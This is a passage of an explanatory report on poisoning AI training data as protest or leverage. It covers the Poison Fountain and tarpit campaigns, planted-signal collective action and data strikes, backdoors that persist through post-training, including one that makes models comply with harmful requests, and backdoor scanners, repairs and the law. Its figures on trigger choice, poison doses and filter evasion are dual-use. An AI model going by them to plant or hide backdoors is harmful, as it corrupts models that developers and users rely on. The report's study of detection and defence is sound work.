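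All three sources in the main count belonged to the tools' developers. The other five had contributed nothing. One blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another served ordinary blog pages. One of the five was an independent site running Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The campaign relies on many website owners passing on its material, and there is no confirmed case of this getting anything into Common Crawl's archive. But eight addresses are a small sample, and owners who want to catch crawlers have good reason not to advertise their sites on Reddit.

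Developers who use Common Crawl discard most of it, so the researchers also searched FineWeb, a filtered dataset built from Common Crawl that other developers can download and train on. FineWeb stops at June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so only Nepenthes pages could have been in it. Common Crawl stored 53 Nepenthes pages in 2025, 36 of them in two crawls. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb built from those two crawls and found one page, whose timestamp matched the archived copy's to the second. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

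One page is about what would be expected from the filter tests, in which FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages, since 3% of 36 is roughly one. This agreement makes the laboratory results for tarpits more believable. One page is also very little, given that the two parts of FineWeb contain more than 443 million documents.

### Why 14 documents are not like 250

These counts are not comparable with the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, because the two kinds of document work differently. The gap between fourteen and 250 therefore doesn't show how many more documents Poison Fountain would need to get into a training corpus. A reader in the thread that atomic128 started raised this problem in January, asking how poison that changed with every request could achieve anything specific.

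All 250 documents in the experiment taught the model the same response to the same trigger, so each one reinforced the others. Poison Fountain, by contrast, writes a new document for every request, and Zhang and colleagues found that each error their checkers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents. For example, one document might misuse a programming command, and the next might get a sports team's name wrong.

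Suppose, as a simplification, that each document shifts a model's parameters by an amount d. If 250 documents all push in the same direction, the total shift is 250d. If they push in random directions, most of the shifts cancel out and the total is typically about √250 × d, or 16d. That total is spread over 250 unrelated subjects, so the model moves by only about d on any one of them.

Clean training data makes the difference larger because it usually includes correct information about the subjects of Poison Fountain's errors, but rarely includes anything about a rare trigger. For example, pages that give the correct radius of the Earth can reduce the effect of a page that gives a wrong one.

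Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, so its share of the corpus is probably the better measure. Even if all 564 archived documents had entered a dataset of 443 million documents, they would have made up about 0.0001% of it. To reach a poison rate of 0.1%, the campaign would need about 443,000 documents to survive filtering. It would need even more to reach that rate across all of FineWeb, because those two crawls supply only part of it.

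The campaign's errors could still do some harm in two ways. First, a model might learn an error about obscure software, because few correct pages would contradict it. Second, although individual errors do not repeat, certain types do, such as reversing the two branches of a decision. With enough examples, a model might learn to make that type of mistake generally. Nobody knows how many examples this would take, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material.

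Any further spread of the poison would also be hard to detect. The obvious method, searching the web for a distinctive error from a Poison Fountain document, finds nothing if each error occurs only once. The phrases that do recur, such as those in software licences, also appear in millions of unpoisoned files. This variety of errors makes Poison Fountain hard to trace, but it also stops the errors from reinforcing one another.

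## Can a group steer a model or bargain with its developer through data?

A group can steer some models with very little data if all its members make the same change. About a hundred people who add the same unusual mark to their data can teach a model to respond to it, whereas Poison Fountain's errors don't reinforce one another because each is different. Using data to bargain with a developer is much harder. In the clearest case of a company giving in to its users over data, the users left the service instead of poisoning data.

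### Striking, poisoning and switching

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines data leverage as the power people have over a company because its technology depends on their data. It describes three ways of using that power. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. They can also poison their data, for example by leaving pop music they hate playing in an empty room so that a music service recommends it to people with similar tastes. Or they can give their data to a competitor, which the paper calls conscious data contribution.

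| Method | What it needs | What it costs | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Privacy tools, or a legal right to have data deleted | Participants get a worse service | Small if few people join, possibly very large if many do |
| Poisoning | Time, bandwidth, and often technical skill and close coordination | Deception, harm to other users, possible legal trouble | Potentially large even for a small group, until the company detects it |
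| Giving data to a competitor | Tools or laws that let people take their data with them | Possible loss of other people's privacy | Large for a small competitor, then diminishing |

Each method has a practical drawback. Deleting data does little if the company keeps a model it has already trained on that data, though in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photographs and the face recognition models it had trained on them. A competitor might reach about 80% of the best possible performance with data from only 20% of a service's users, but it would still need money and customers. Poisoning often hurts people other than its intended targets. Someone who lies on a dating site spoils other users' recommendations, and someone who vandalises Wikipedia harms its readers and every developer that uses it.

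Vincent and colleagues suggest that a group could poison some of its data and offer the "antidote" in return for a concession. But a developer has no reason to bargain over poison it doesn't know about, and it can delete any poison it locates. The researchers point out that if the developer deletes the poisoned data, the poisoning amounts to a strike, since the company loses that data. The group also cannot undo what a model has already learned, so it can only offer to identify the remaining poison or stop producing more.

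Nightshade partly avoids this problem because its makers warn of the risk in general, without saying which pictures are poisoned. But no organisation can promise on behalf of all Nightshade users that they will stop poisoning. Poison Fountain aims to cause damage and offers no conditions under which it would stop.

### A strike by 30% of users

In 2021, MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* reported that a strike by 30% of users could cut a film recommender's accuracy by 50%, but the simulation behind this claim showed a much smaller drop.

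In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen used a million film ratings by 6,040 people from MovieLens, a collection often used to test recommenders. For a person who had given at least four stars to ten of the films in a test, for example, the researchers counted how many of those favourites were among the ten films the system ranked highest for that person. With everyone's data, the system found 77.4% of the favourites. When 30% of users withheld their data but kept using the service, it found 76.7%.

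The 50% is a share of the benefit of personalisation. A system that ranked films the same way for everyone, by average rating, found about 76.0%. Personal data added only 1.4 percentage points to that, and the strike removed half of the gain. On a dataset with 20 million ratings, a strike by the same share of users removed 37.0% of the benefit, and most of the loss fell on the strikers themselves. The researchers argue that small differences in this score can be worth a lot of money. They cite Netflix, where personalisation made people two to four times as likely to engage with recommended items.

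If the same 30% of users left the service altogether, the score fell to 53.9%. The researchers counted every favourite of an absent user as missed, so losing 30% of the audience would by itself reduce the score to about 54.2% (0.7 × 77.4%). Almost all the damage therefore came from losing customers, as in an ordinary boycott, rather than from losing their data.

Thirty per cent is also an ambitious target. The researchers chose it partly because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. But those figures combine people acting for every cause, and a single campaign would struggle to recruit as many.

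A strike may have more effect in a small field. When half the fans of horror films withheld their data, recommendations for the other horror fans got worse by about seven times as much as those for everyone else, but the decline was still only 0.24%.

### Planting a signal

A group that alters its data instead of withholding it can choose what a model learns. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large such a group needs to be. Its main example is a website for freelancers, where software labels people's résumés with skills. Members of the group agree on a signal, such as an unusual character, and a target label, such as "web developer". Each member adds the signal to their résumé and changes its label to the target. The company then trains its model on everyone's data, and the group succeeds if the model gives the target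 label to any résumé that contains the signal.

Success, S(α), is the share of all people who would get the target label if they added the signal. The main theorem gives a minimum for it:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × (((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)) × ξ

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ (xi) is an upper limit on how often the signal occurs naturally, as a share of the unaltered data.
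- Δ (delta) measures the competition from other labels. Among unaltered résumés with the signal, it is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the target label. It can never exceed 1.
- ε (epsilon) is the learner's own error, measured by how far the probabilities behind its decisions are from the true ones in the data. It is 0 for a perfect learner and must be below 0.5.

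Suppose a group supplies 0.5% of the data, its signal occurs naturally in 0.1% of cases, Δ is 1 and the learner is perfect. The middle fraction is then 1, and the guarantee is 1 − (0.995 / 0.005) × 0.001 = 0.801, or about 80%.

For example, suppose the group contributes 500 of 100,000 résumés, and about 100 of the others contain its signal by chance. A perfect learner chooses whichever label is more common among résumés of the same kind. The group's résumés outnumber the chance examples five to one overall, but not necessarily within each kind. In the worst case, the 100 chance examples all have a different label and fall among the kinds of résumé where the group has fewest members. There they could outnumber about 100 of the group's résumés, leaving the group with a majority for the other 80%.

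An imperfect learner weakens the guarantee by multiplying the part that the formula subtracts from 1. With an error of 0.1, the guarantee in this example falls to 75%, and with an error of 0.4 it falls to less than 1%. (This is the corrected formula from 2024, after another researcher found a mistake in how the original paper handled the learner's error.)

The group does best by choosing a rare signal. To raise the guarantee from 80% to 90% with the same signal and a perfect learner, the group would need about 1% of the data. With a signal ten times rarer, 0.1% would be enough. If nobody else used the signal, the formula would guarantee success for a group of any size. This agrees with the finding that the number of documents with a rare trigger matters more than their share of the corpus, although a real model needs a fair number of examples of the trigger before it learns anything.

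When people cannot choose their own labels, as is often the case, only members who already have the target label add the signal, and success depends on how plausible that label is for everybody else. If the target label has at least a 50% chance of being right for any résumé, the guarantee in the example is still 80%. If that minimum is 10%, the guarantee disappears, and the group would need 4.5% of the data to restore it.

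### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 real résumés from a freelancing website, using 25,000 to train a small language model and the rest to test it. The model chose from ten labels for work in information technology. After every 20 words in the group's résumés, the researchers inserted a signal, a small dash that appeared nowhere else in the dataset. They trained the model more than 2,000 times, varying the size of the group.

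When members changed both the text and the label, the group succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, the group needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label. That was 1% of the whole dataset when the target was database administrator and 5% when it was software developer, a much more common label. Even then, the model only added the target to its list of labels for a résumé and did not reliably rank it first.

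Two further tests supported the theory. The group controlled the first label much more easily when the researchers randomised some of the training labels, because this weakened the evidence for competing labels. The group also did better when the model trained for longer, so a developer that trains its model more thoroughly may make the group's job easier.

In security terms, the dash is a trigger and the scheme is a backdoor. But Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the freelancers pursue legitimate interests that differ from the company's. An employer might disagree, since the dash produces the label "web developer" whether or not the applicant can build a website.

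The freelancers also have to persuade one another to take part. Suppose joining places a burden c on each person, and someone who stays out gets a share γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if success, S(α), is greater than c / (1 − γ). If the burden is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people will start to join of their own accord once success passes 40%. But anyone who hears about the dash can use it without having helped to plant it, so outsiders could get most of the benefit. If they get 90%, success would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible, and the organisers would have to give people another reason to join.

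### Rival groups and cautious developers

An organiser cannot calculate the theorem's guarantee in advance, because it depends partly on data that only the company can see. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) had a group's members estimate the missing quantities from their own data before altering it. They simulated a campaign to make a platform with a million users rate certain SUVs as poor. The group needed just under 5% of users to succeed but could be confident of success only with about 10%, so a careful organiser would recruit about twice as many people as necessary.

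Both percentages are far higher than in the résumé experiment, probably because the signal was an ordinary description of a car rather than a mark nobody else used. The estimates improve as the group grows, so 10% of a large platform's users can predict their success more accurately than 10% of a small one's. The method assumes that members resemble other users before they change anything, but the researchers acknowledge that people who campaign against SUVs probably have less data about SUVs.

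Groups can also ruin each other's campaigns by accident. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios et al., 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups that used different characters and wanted different labels. With one pair of characters, both groups succeeded, and at low levels of participation they helped each other. With another pair, a group's success could fall to about 25%, from nearly 100% when it acted alone. The characters in the second pair never appeared in the original résumés, which the theorem suggests is the best choice. But the software that splits text into tokens treated the two characters as the same, so the model received a single signal with two contradictory labels.

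The two groups would have had to talk to each other, or know a good deal about the company's software, to avoid this. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to any number of groups. Another group reduces a group's guarantee in proportion to its size and to how strongly its altered data connects the signal with a different label, but can raise the guarantee if the labels agree. Each group can calculate its own guarantee with only partial knowledge of the others, but the less it knows, the more pessimistic the guarantee has to be.

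A developer's privacy measures can also weaken a group's influence. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a trained model. To enforce it, a developer usually caps the influence of each example on every update to the parameters and then adds random noise. The cap limits how much each member can change the model, and the noise can mask the effect of a small group. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on four datasets, including the résumés, in which a group needed more members to succeed under stricter privacy settings.

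Privacy protection therefore helps people as individuals but makes it harder for them to act together. A company could use privacy as an excuse to resist its users, though Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that any company has. But privacy settings strict enough to stop a large group also made the model considerably less accurate.

Poisoned data that seems to have failed may still have an effect later. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in language models of up to 8 billion parameters during the first stage of post-training. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests was enough to make it comply with more than 90% of such requests when the trigger was present. Training on clean human preference data then reduced that rate almost to zero. In one common form of preference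 training, poisoning 5% of the preferences had very little effect by itself, but it restored the backdoor in models already poisoned in the first stage.

A group that reached only one stage could wrongly conclude that its effort was wasted, and testing each stage separately could give a developer false assurance that it was safe. This result comes from a single actor who used the same trigger at both stages, so it provides little evidence about unconnected groups with different aims.

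### Refusing low-paid orders

People who cannot access a system's training data can sometimes influence it through how they use it. In the #DeclineNow campaign, drivers for the American delivery company DoorDash agreed to reject low-paying orders so that the company's software would raise the pay on offer. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager cite the campaign in *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) as an example of collective action on a deployed system. The software didn't need retraining because it responded to each refusal immediately.

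This was closer to a traditional strike, with the company's software in place of a manager who has to find somebody to do the job. It was not data poisoning, because the drivers really were unwilling to work for the pay offered and so gave the software no false information.

Such a campaign needs much wider support than a planted signal does. Suppose, as a simplification, that the software offers an order to five drivers before it raises the pay. If half the drivers have joined the campaign, all five will refuse only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). That rises to 33% if 80% of drivers have joined, and to 77% if 95% have. Drivers who stay out can take the orders that members refuse and still get the higher pay when it comes.

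Bhange and colleagues propose a more technical method for users whom a system serves badly. Their example is a photo-sharing site that often mislabels certain people's pictures, so other users can't find the pictures. Members of a group send test pictures to the site and pool the labels it returns to train their own imitation of its model. They use the imitation to find a small change for each kind of picture that pushes it towards the correct label, and add this change to their pictures before uploading them.

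In a test with 100 kinds of picture, the group raised accuracy on the worst-served kinds to 83.0% with 22,000 queries to the site's model. Users working alone reached 97.9%, because each could tailor the change to a single picture, but 1,000 of them needed 2.3 million queries in total. When each person was limited to 2,500 queries, a group of three to six was enough to match what users achieved alone.

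Technically this is evasion, although the aim is to make the model give the right answer. The method depends on honest members, because somebody could also use it to push a picture towards a wrong label. The group would also have to start again whenever the site replaced its model.

### Have companies given way?

In January 2021, after Facebook announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company, millions of people deleted their WhatsApp accounts and moved to competitors such as Signal and Telegram. Facebook then delayed the change but did not cancel it. MIT Technology Review treats this as an example of data leverage, and users did combine a data strike with giving data to competitors. But Facebook was also losing customers, and in the film simulation, losing customers did far more harm than losing data.

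The article's example of poisoning is much weaker. AdNauseam, a browser extension, clicks on every advertisement to hide what the user likes. Google announced in 2021 that it would stop tracking individuals across the web to target advertisements, and Nicholas Vincent thought AdNauseam might have contributed. But he was not sure that Google had changed its practice, and said that only the company could know how much such a campaign had affected its systems.

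There seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has offered a licence, an opt-out or a payment because of poisoning. Well-known concessions have other explanations. OpenAI and the Associated Press announced a licence for the agency's news archive in July 2023, before the Nightshade paper appeared. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors' claim for damages gave Anthropic a reason to pay whether or not anyone had poisoned its data.

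Poisoning may have influenced developers who have kept quiet about it, since admitting it would encourage more people to try. The timing of any change in a developer's behavior won't show whether poisoning caused it, because artists and publishers sued developers, blocked their crawlers and adopted cloaking tools within the same few years. Internal documents that a company has to disclose in a lawsuit might provide better evidence. It could also help to know whether a developer offered better terms to artists who used Nightshade than to similar artists who had only blocked its crawler.

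Research on poisoning has led some people to adopt defences. In response to the work on expired domains, some dataset maintainers added digital fingerprints, which they could do without negotiating with anyone.

### Publishing for future models

A group may also want to influence a model without damaging it or demanding anything from its developer. For example, an animal welfare charity could publish thousands of sincere essays, hoping that future models will take animal suffering more seriously. This would still be data poisoning, but the essays would not have to contain anything false or hidden, and a developer might be glad to have them.

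The experiment with articles scripted by the Chinese government suggests that this could work, at least in a concentrated dose. But clean post-training might weaken the effect, as it weakened small models' preference for one company over another. Developers also use post-training to shape how a model answers moral questions.

The theorem about planted signals also suggests why a broad value is harder to plant than a response to an odd character. Suppose 5% of the data is already about animals, all of it at odds with the charity's view. Even with a perfect learner, the charity would need to supply 20% of the data for an 80% guarantee, compared with 0.5% for the rare signal in the earlier example. These numbers are only an illustration, because language models are not simple classifiers, but they suggest that the charity would do better to write about a neglected subject, such as the welfare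 of farmed shrimp, than about animals in general.

Its opponents, such as a farming association, could publish their own essays about shrimp, and the two campaigns might largely cancel out. Karan and colleagues found something similar in a film recommender, where one group tried to promote some films and another tried to demote others. Each group made the other less effective, even though the researchers had chosen them for their very different tastes.

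## How do developers and the law respond to poisoned data?

Developers can choose their data sources carefully, check the content, search trained models for backdoors, and repair or retrain a poisoned model. None of these defences is reliable by itself, and they all work in much the same way whether the poison comes from a propagandist or an artist. The law is less settled. No prosecutor seems to have charged anyone with poisoning training data in protest, and no developer seems to have sued over it.

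### Choosing and tracing sources

A developer can keep out much of the poison by favouring publishers it knows, giving less weight to anonymous web text, and recording where each document came from. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends treating the origin of training data as part of an agent's security, because a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document. In its experiments, the full dose was about 500,000 documents, so a filter that caught 99.5% of them would leave 2,500. That was still enough to make the largest agent issue the planted command on 1.4% of tasks, given 32 tries at each. The simpler gibberish backdoor needs 250 documents, so an attacker who expected a filter to catch 99% of the poison could publish 25,000.

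Records of where data came from also help after an attack. If a website turns out to have published poisoned data, the developer can find everything else collected from that site. But a reputable site can contain text written by strangers, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* showed that comments planted on other people's pages can survive curation.

A stricter approach is to train only on text that anyone may legally reuse. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it. The models did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were then about two years old. Developers who take this approach therefore give up some quality, though the models are still good enough for many uses.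 The approach gives only limited protection against poisoning, because permission to use a text does not guarantee that the text is sound. The Common Pile includes Wikipedia and public code, which strangers can edit or upload.

### Checking whether the content is correct

Public curation pipelines mostly check the form of a text, so they let through much of Poison Fountain's faulty material. Checking whether a text is true is harder, and the best result comes from medicine. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard tests stayed the same. The researchers then compared the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases.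 The comparison caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

The method screens a model's answers after training, so the model itself stays poisoned. It also needs a reference work that experts accept. Medicine has several, but no reference work could settle whether Citroën makes better cars than Renault.

Without such a reference, a developer can look for examples that seem out of place. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several such filters on 5,040 harmless training examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Most versions found no poison. The best missed most of it, scoring 0.378 on a scale where 1 means catching every poisoned example and flagging no harmless ones. *Phantom Transfer* reports a poison that survived 11 defences of this general type, even when the filter had a full description of the attack. However, most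 of those tests used datasets in which every example was poisoned.

A developer could also have a language model check all the training data for poison. At 10 cents per million tokens, reading 11 trillion tokens once would cost $1.1 million, which a large company can afford. False alarms might be a bigger problem, since each one removes good data.

### Searching a trained model for backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner built at Microsoft that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different settings. It then collects recurring phrases and tests them as possible triggers.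 A real trigger usually makes the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal answer. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models of up to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply to their trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of clearing all 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055), and a 20% false-alarm rate would make it useless to a public library hosting hundreds of thousands of models.

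The scanner takes little compute because it runs the model without training it. But it needs the model's files, so customers who can access a model only through the developer's servers cannot use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and recommends it as one defence among several. The tests also used backdoors added by fine-tuning, and a model may memorise a few hundred documents less thoroughly when they are scattered through a pretraining corpus.

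Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for this kind of memorisation in a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of it. Their alternative is to take a model they believe to be clean and train it, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, to match the suspect model's internal activity. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but never sees the trigger. For any new prompt x, the researchers then add up the differences between the two models:

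s(x) = Σ ‖hₗ(x) − gₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ and gₗ are the activity of the suspect and its imitator at layer l, and the sum covers all the layers. A high score means the suspect is doing something its imitator never learned. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score highly, which gives an auditor a clue about the trigger.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for each of eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the top ten groups scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. Training the imitator takes about as much compute as a short round of post-training. However, the researchers deliberately included a few subjects close to the triggers in the prompts, and an auditor could not be certain of having done the same.

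*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of trigger-hunting so far. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. Their most successful method, also the crudest, was to try about 24,000 tokens one at a time and see which one caused the behaviour most often. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. This overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted each candidate in the right place. The method is also slow, needing about 3.6 million answers per model (24,000 candidates × 150 prompts).

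One of Hughes and colleagues' backdoors made the model hostile whenever the conversation turned to a particular person. It had no special trigger word, and an auditor who did not already suspect a link to that person would be unlikely to find it. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

A developer that cannot rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage. An agent has to issue a command before it can harm anything, so software can check each command, run it in isolation, or ask a person to approve it. *Agentic Backdoors* considers these safeguards more practical than relying on clean data, though it did not measure how well they work. Approvals slow the agent down, and they do not protect against a backdoor that only changes which car a model recommends.

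### Repairing the model

The most reliable fix is to remove the poisoned data and retrain the model. Retraining a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the developer first has to identify the poisoned data.

Repairs that take less computation have a mixed record. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier work that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. It also cites a more specialised kind of training that interferes with the model's internal activity, which removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. *Patronus* (2025) describes a repair that adjusts all of a model's parameters and needs three passes through its training data. The error that the repair tries to reduce fell from 0.151 to 0.015, but this measures training progress, not how often an attack would still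 succeed.

By contrast, *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that researchers could not repair a backdoored search component with 27,500 clean examples. They trained the component on these examples for up to 30 passes, tried deleting 30% of its parameters before training, and tried planting a second backdoor and making the component unlearn that one. The component still behaved very differently when the original trigger was present.

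Cutting out parts of a model can weaken a backdoor, but it also weakens the model's other abilities. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components from their models, a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers worked 7% to 10% of the time, down from about 21%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. A second backdoor, which made replies negative, worked more often after the researchers removed 90% of the components, even though the models' general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

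### The poisoner's motive

None of these methods takes the poisoner's motive into account. A filter that rejects a false claim about an image generator will do so whether the author is a foreign official, a rival firm or an angry illustrator. A detector that finds altered pictures will flag an artist's cloak as well as a saboteur's poison. Microsoft counts the hidden marks that companies put in their own models to prove ownership as backdoors, and says its scanner may miss them.

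Developers come closest to considering the motives behind data when they choose sources, because they can exclude a publisher based on who it is. The developers of TildeOpen did this when they removed websites under EU sanctions. But a publisher's identity is only a rough guide to its motives, and it is no guide when the author is anonymous.

The developer's staff can still consider motive when they decide whether to leave a cloaked picture out of the training data, as the artist wants, or remove the cloak and train on the picture. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who helped design the scanner, also co-wrote *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which asked companies not to strengthen some systems against protesters. His scanner can't distinguish protesters from other attackers, but few people would want it to ignore a backdoor that runs commands on strangers' computers.

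### Licences and opt-outs as a defence

A developer could also try to remove the reason for poisoning by paying for data or respecting requests not to use it. This might work with many artists, who mainly object to the lack of consent and payment. It would not discourage propagandists or marketers, who want developers to take their material, or satisfy Poison Fountain, which has set no terms for stopping. No study seems to have measured whether developers who license their data encounter less poisoned data.

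Respecting opt-outs also protects a developer more directly, because a crawler that stays off a site when asked never collects the poisoned data there. But a picture treated with Nightshade can be copied to a site that allows crawling, where it will affect developers that honour opt-outs as much as those that ignore them. The artist can spare a developer that honours opt-outs only by giving it clean copies.

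A licence can provide those copies, a promise that nobody has altered them, and a named supplier to sue if somebody has. But licences are expensive. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. It would also be impossible for a developer to negotiate with the owner of every small website.

As independent news outlets have opted out of web datasets, government-controlled outlets now supply a larger share of the state-funded news that remains. A developer that respects every opt-out may therefore face less protest but take in more propaganda, unless it pays for independent news.

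EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out, for instance in a form that a crawler can read. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

### US computer-crime law

How the law treats a poisoner depends largely on how the material reached the developer.

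| Act | US computer-crime law | UK computer-crime law | Contract with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a developer's systems to alter its data | Offence | Offence | A breach, for staff and customers |
| Sending bad examples through a service's feedback tool | Probably an offence, given intent to cause damage | Probably an offence, given intent or recklessness | Usually a breach of the terms of service |
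| Publishing poison on one's own website | Untested | Untested | Usually no contract |
| Publishing a false page for chatbots to retrieve | Doubtful, since the model still works | Doubtful | Usually no contract |

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. One provision forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation. Another, more relevant to poisoning, forbids knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage to a computer without authorisation. Under the Act, damage includes impairing the integrity of data, software or a whole system, or making it harder to use.

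In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) considered a poisoned medical dataset that changed the recommended dose for a tenth of patients by 359%, and thought this could plausibly violate the Act. They were less sure about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and began posting racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016. People were supposed to talk to Tay, so it is hard to say when an ordinary message became malicious or when the chatbot was damaged.

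Two years later, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, were more confident that poisoning breaks the rule against damage. But they analysed a customer who sends bad examples to a company through the company's feedback tool, whereas someone who publishes on her own website sends the developer nothing until its crawler requests the page.

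Her lawyer could argue that the developer chose to copy the page and train on it, and that she never touched its computers. A prosecutor could answer that the Act covers anyone who causes a transmission, and that the participants in Poison Fountain set up their servers specifically to send poisoned data to AI crawlers. They would also disagree about whether poisoning damages a model. It still runs and its files are intact, but its answers are less reliable, which might count as impaired integrity.

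In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not break the access provision merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted such a narrow reading in 2020 and hoped it would push companies to build better defences instead of relying on their terms of service. The ruling left the damage provision in place, but the court remarked that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A developer would have to persuade a court that causing a model to produce false information is more like corrupting a file than misinforming a reader.

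An older case about a protest gives developers some help. In 2011 a federal appeals court let the housebuilder Pulte Homes sue a union that had flooded its phone lines and email accounts during a labour dispute. The court rejected the claim of unauthorised access, because anyone could call or write to the company, but allowed the claim of intentional damage despite the union's reasons for sending the messages. The comparison with data poisoning is imperfect, though, because the union's messages were unsolicited, whereas a crawler requests every page it receives.

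A case against an artist who alters her own pictures looks weak. Poison Fountain is at greater legal risk because it targets crawlers and has announced that it wants to damage AI systems, which would make it easier for a prosecutor to prove intent. To sue, a developer would usually have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Retraining a model would cost far more than that, but the developer would also have to prove that the defendant's poison made retraining necessary.

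### Computer-crime law in Britain and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may fit poisoning better than the American statute does. Section 3 covers anyone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, intending to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data. Recklessness about causing such impairment is also sufficient. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Poisoned training data is unreliable almost by definition, so the dispute would mostly be about whether the act was authorised.

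In 2006 the High Court considered the case of a teenager who had sent about five million emails to his former employer. The court held that people who have an email address implicitly consent to receiving messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt their system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a developer consents to receiving web pages, but not poisoned ones. The defence would reply that the teenager sent his emails uninvited, and that publishing a page is not an act in relation to the developer's computer.

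EU law leaves a similar gap. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally damage or alter computer data "without right", but it doesn't specify whether an author has a right to mislead the software that copies her page.

In all these places, guilt depends heavily on whether someone intended to cause damage and very little on why. In 2013 a London court jailed two members of the hacking group Anonymous over attacks that overloaded websites including PayPal's. The group was protesting against PayPal's refusal to process donations to WikiLeaks. A sympathetic motive can still influence whether prosecutors bring a case and how severe the sentence is.

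### Contract and copyright

Liability for breach of contract rarely depends on motive. Someone who uploads deliberately broken code to a sharing site, or feeds false ratings to a chatbot, has probably broken the terms of service, whether for money or on principle. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2020 that companies could sue for breach of contract under state law without relying on computer-crime law. But a developer usually has no contract with the owner of a website its crawler visits.

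Many website owners publish terms that forbid scraping, but a crawler's operator may never have agreed to them. Copyright law can also override such terms. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had copied public posts by X's users, partly because X was trying to control material whose copyright belonged to other people.

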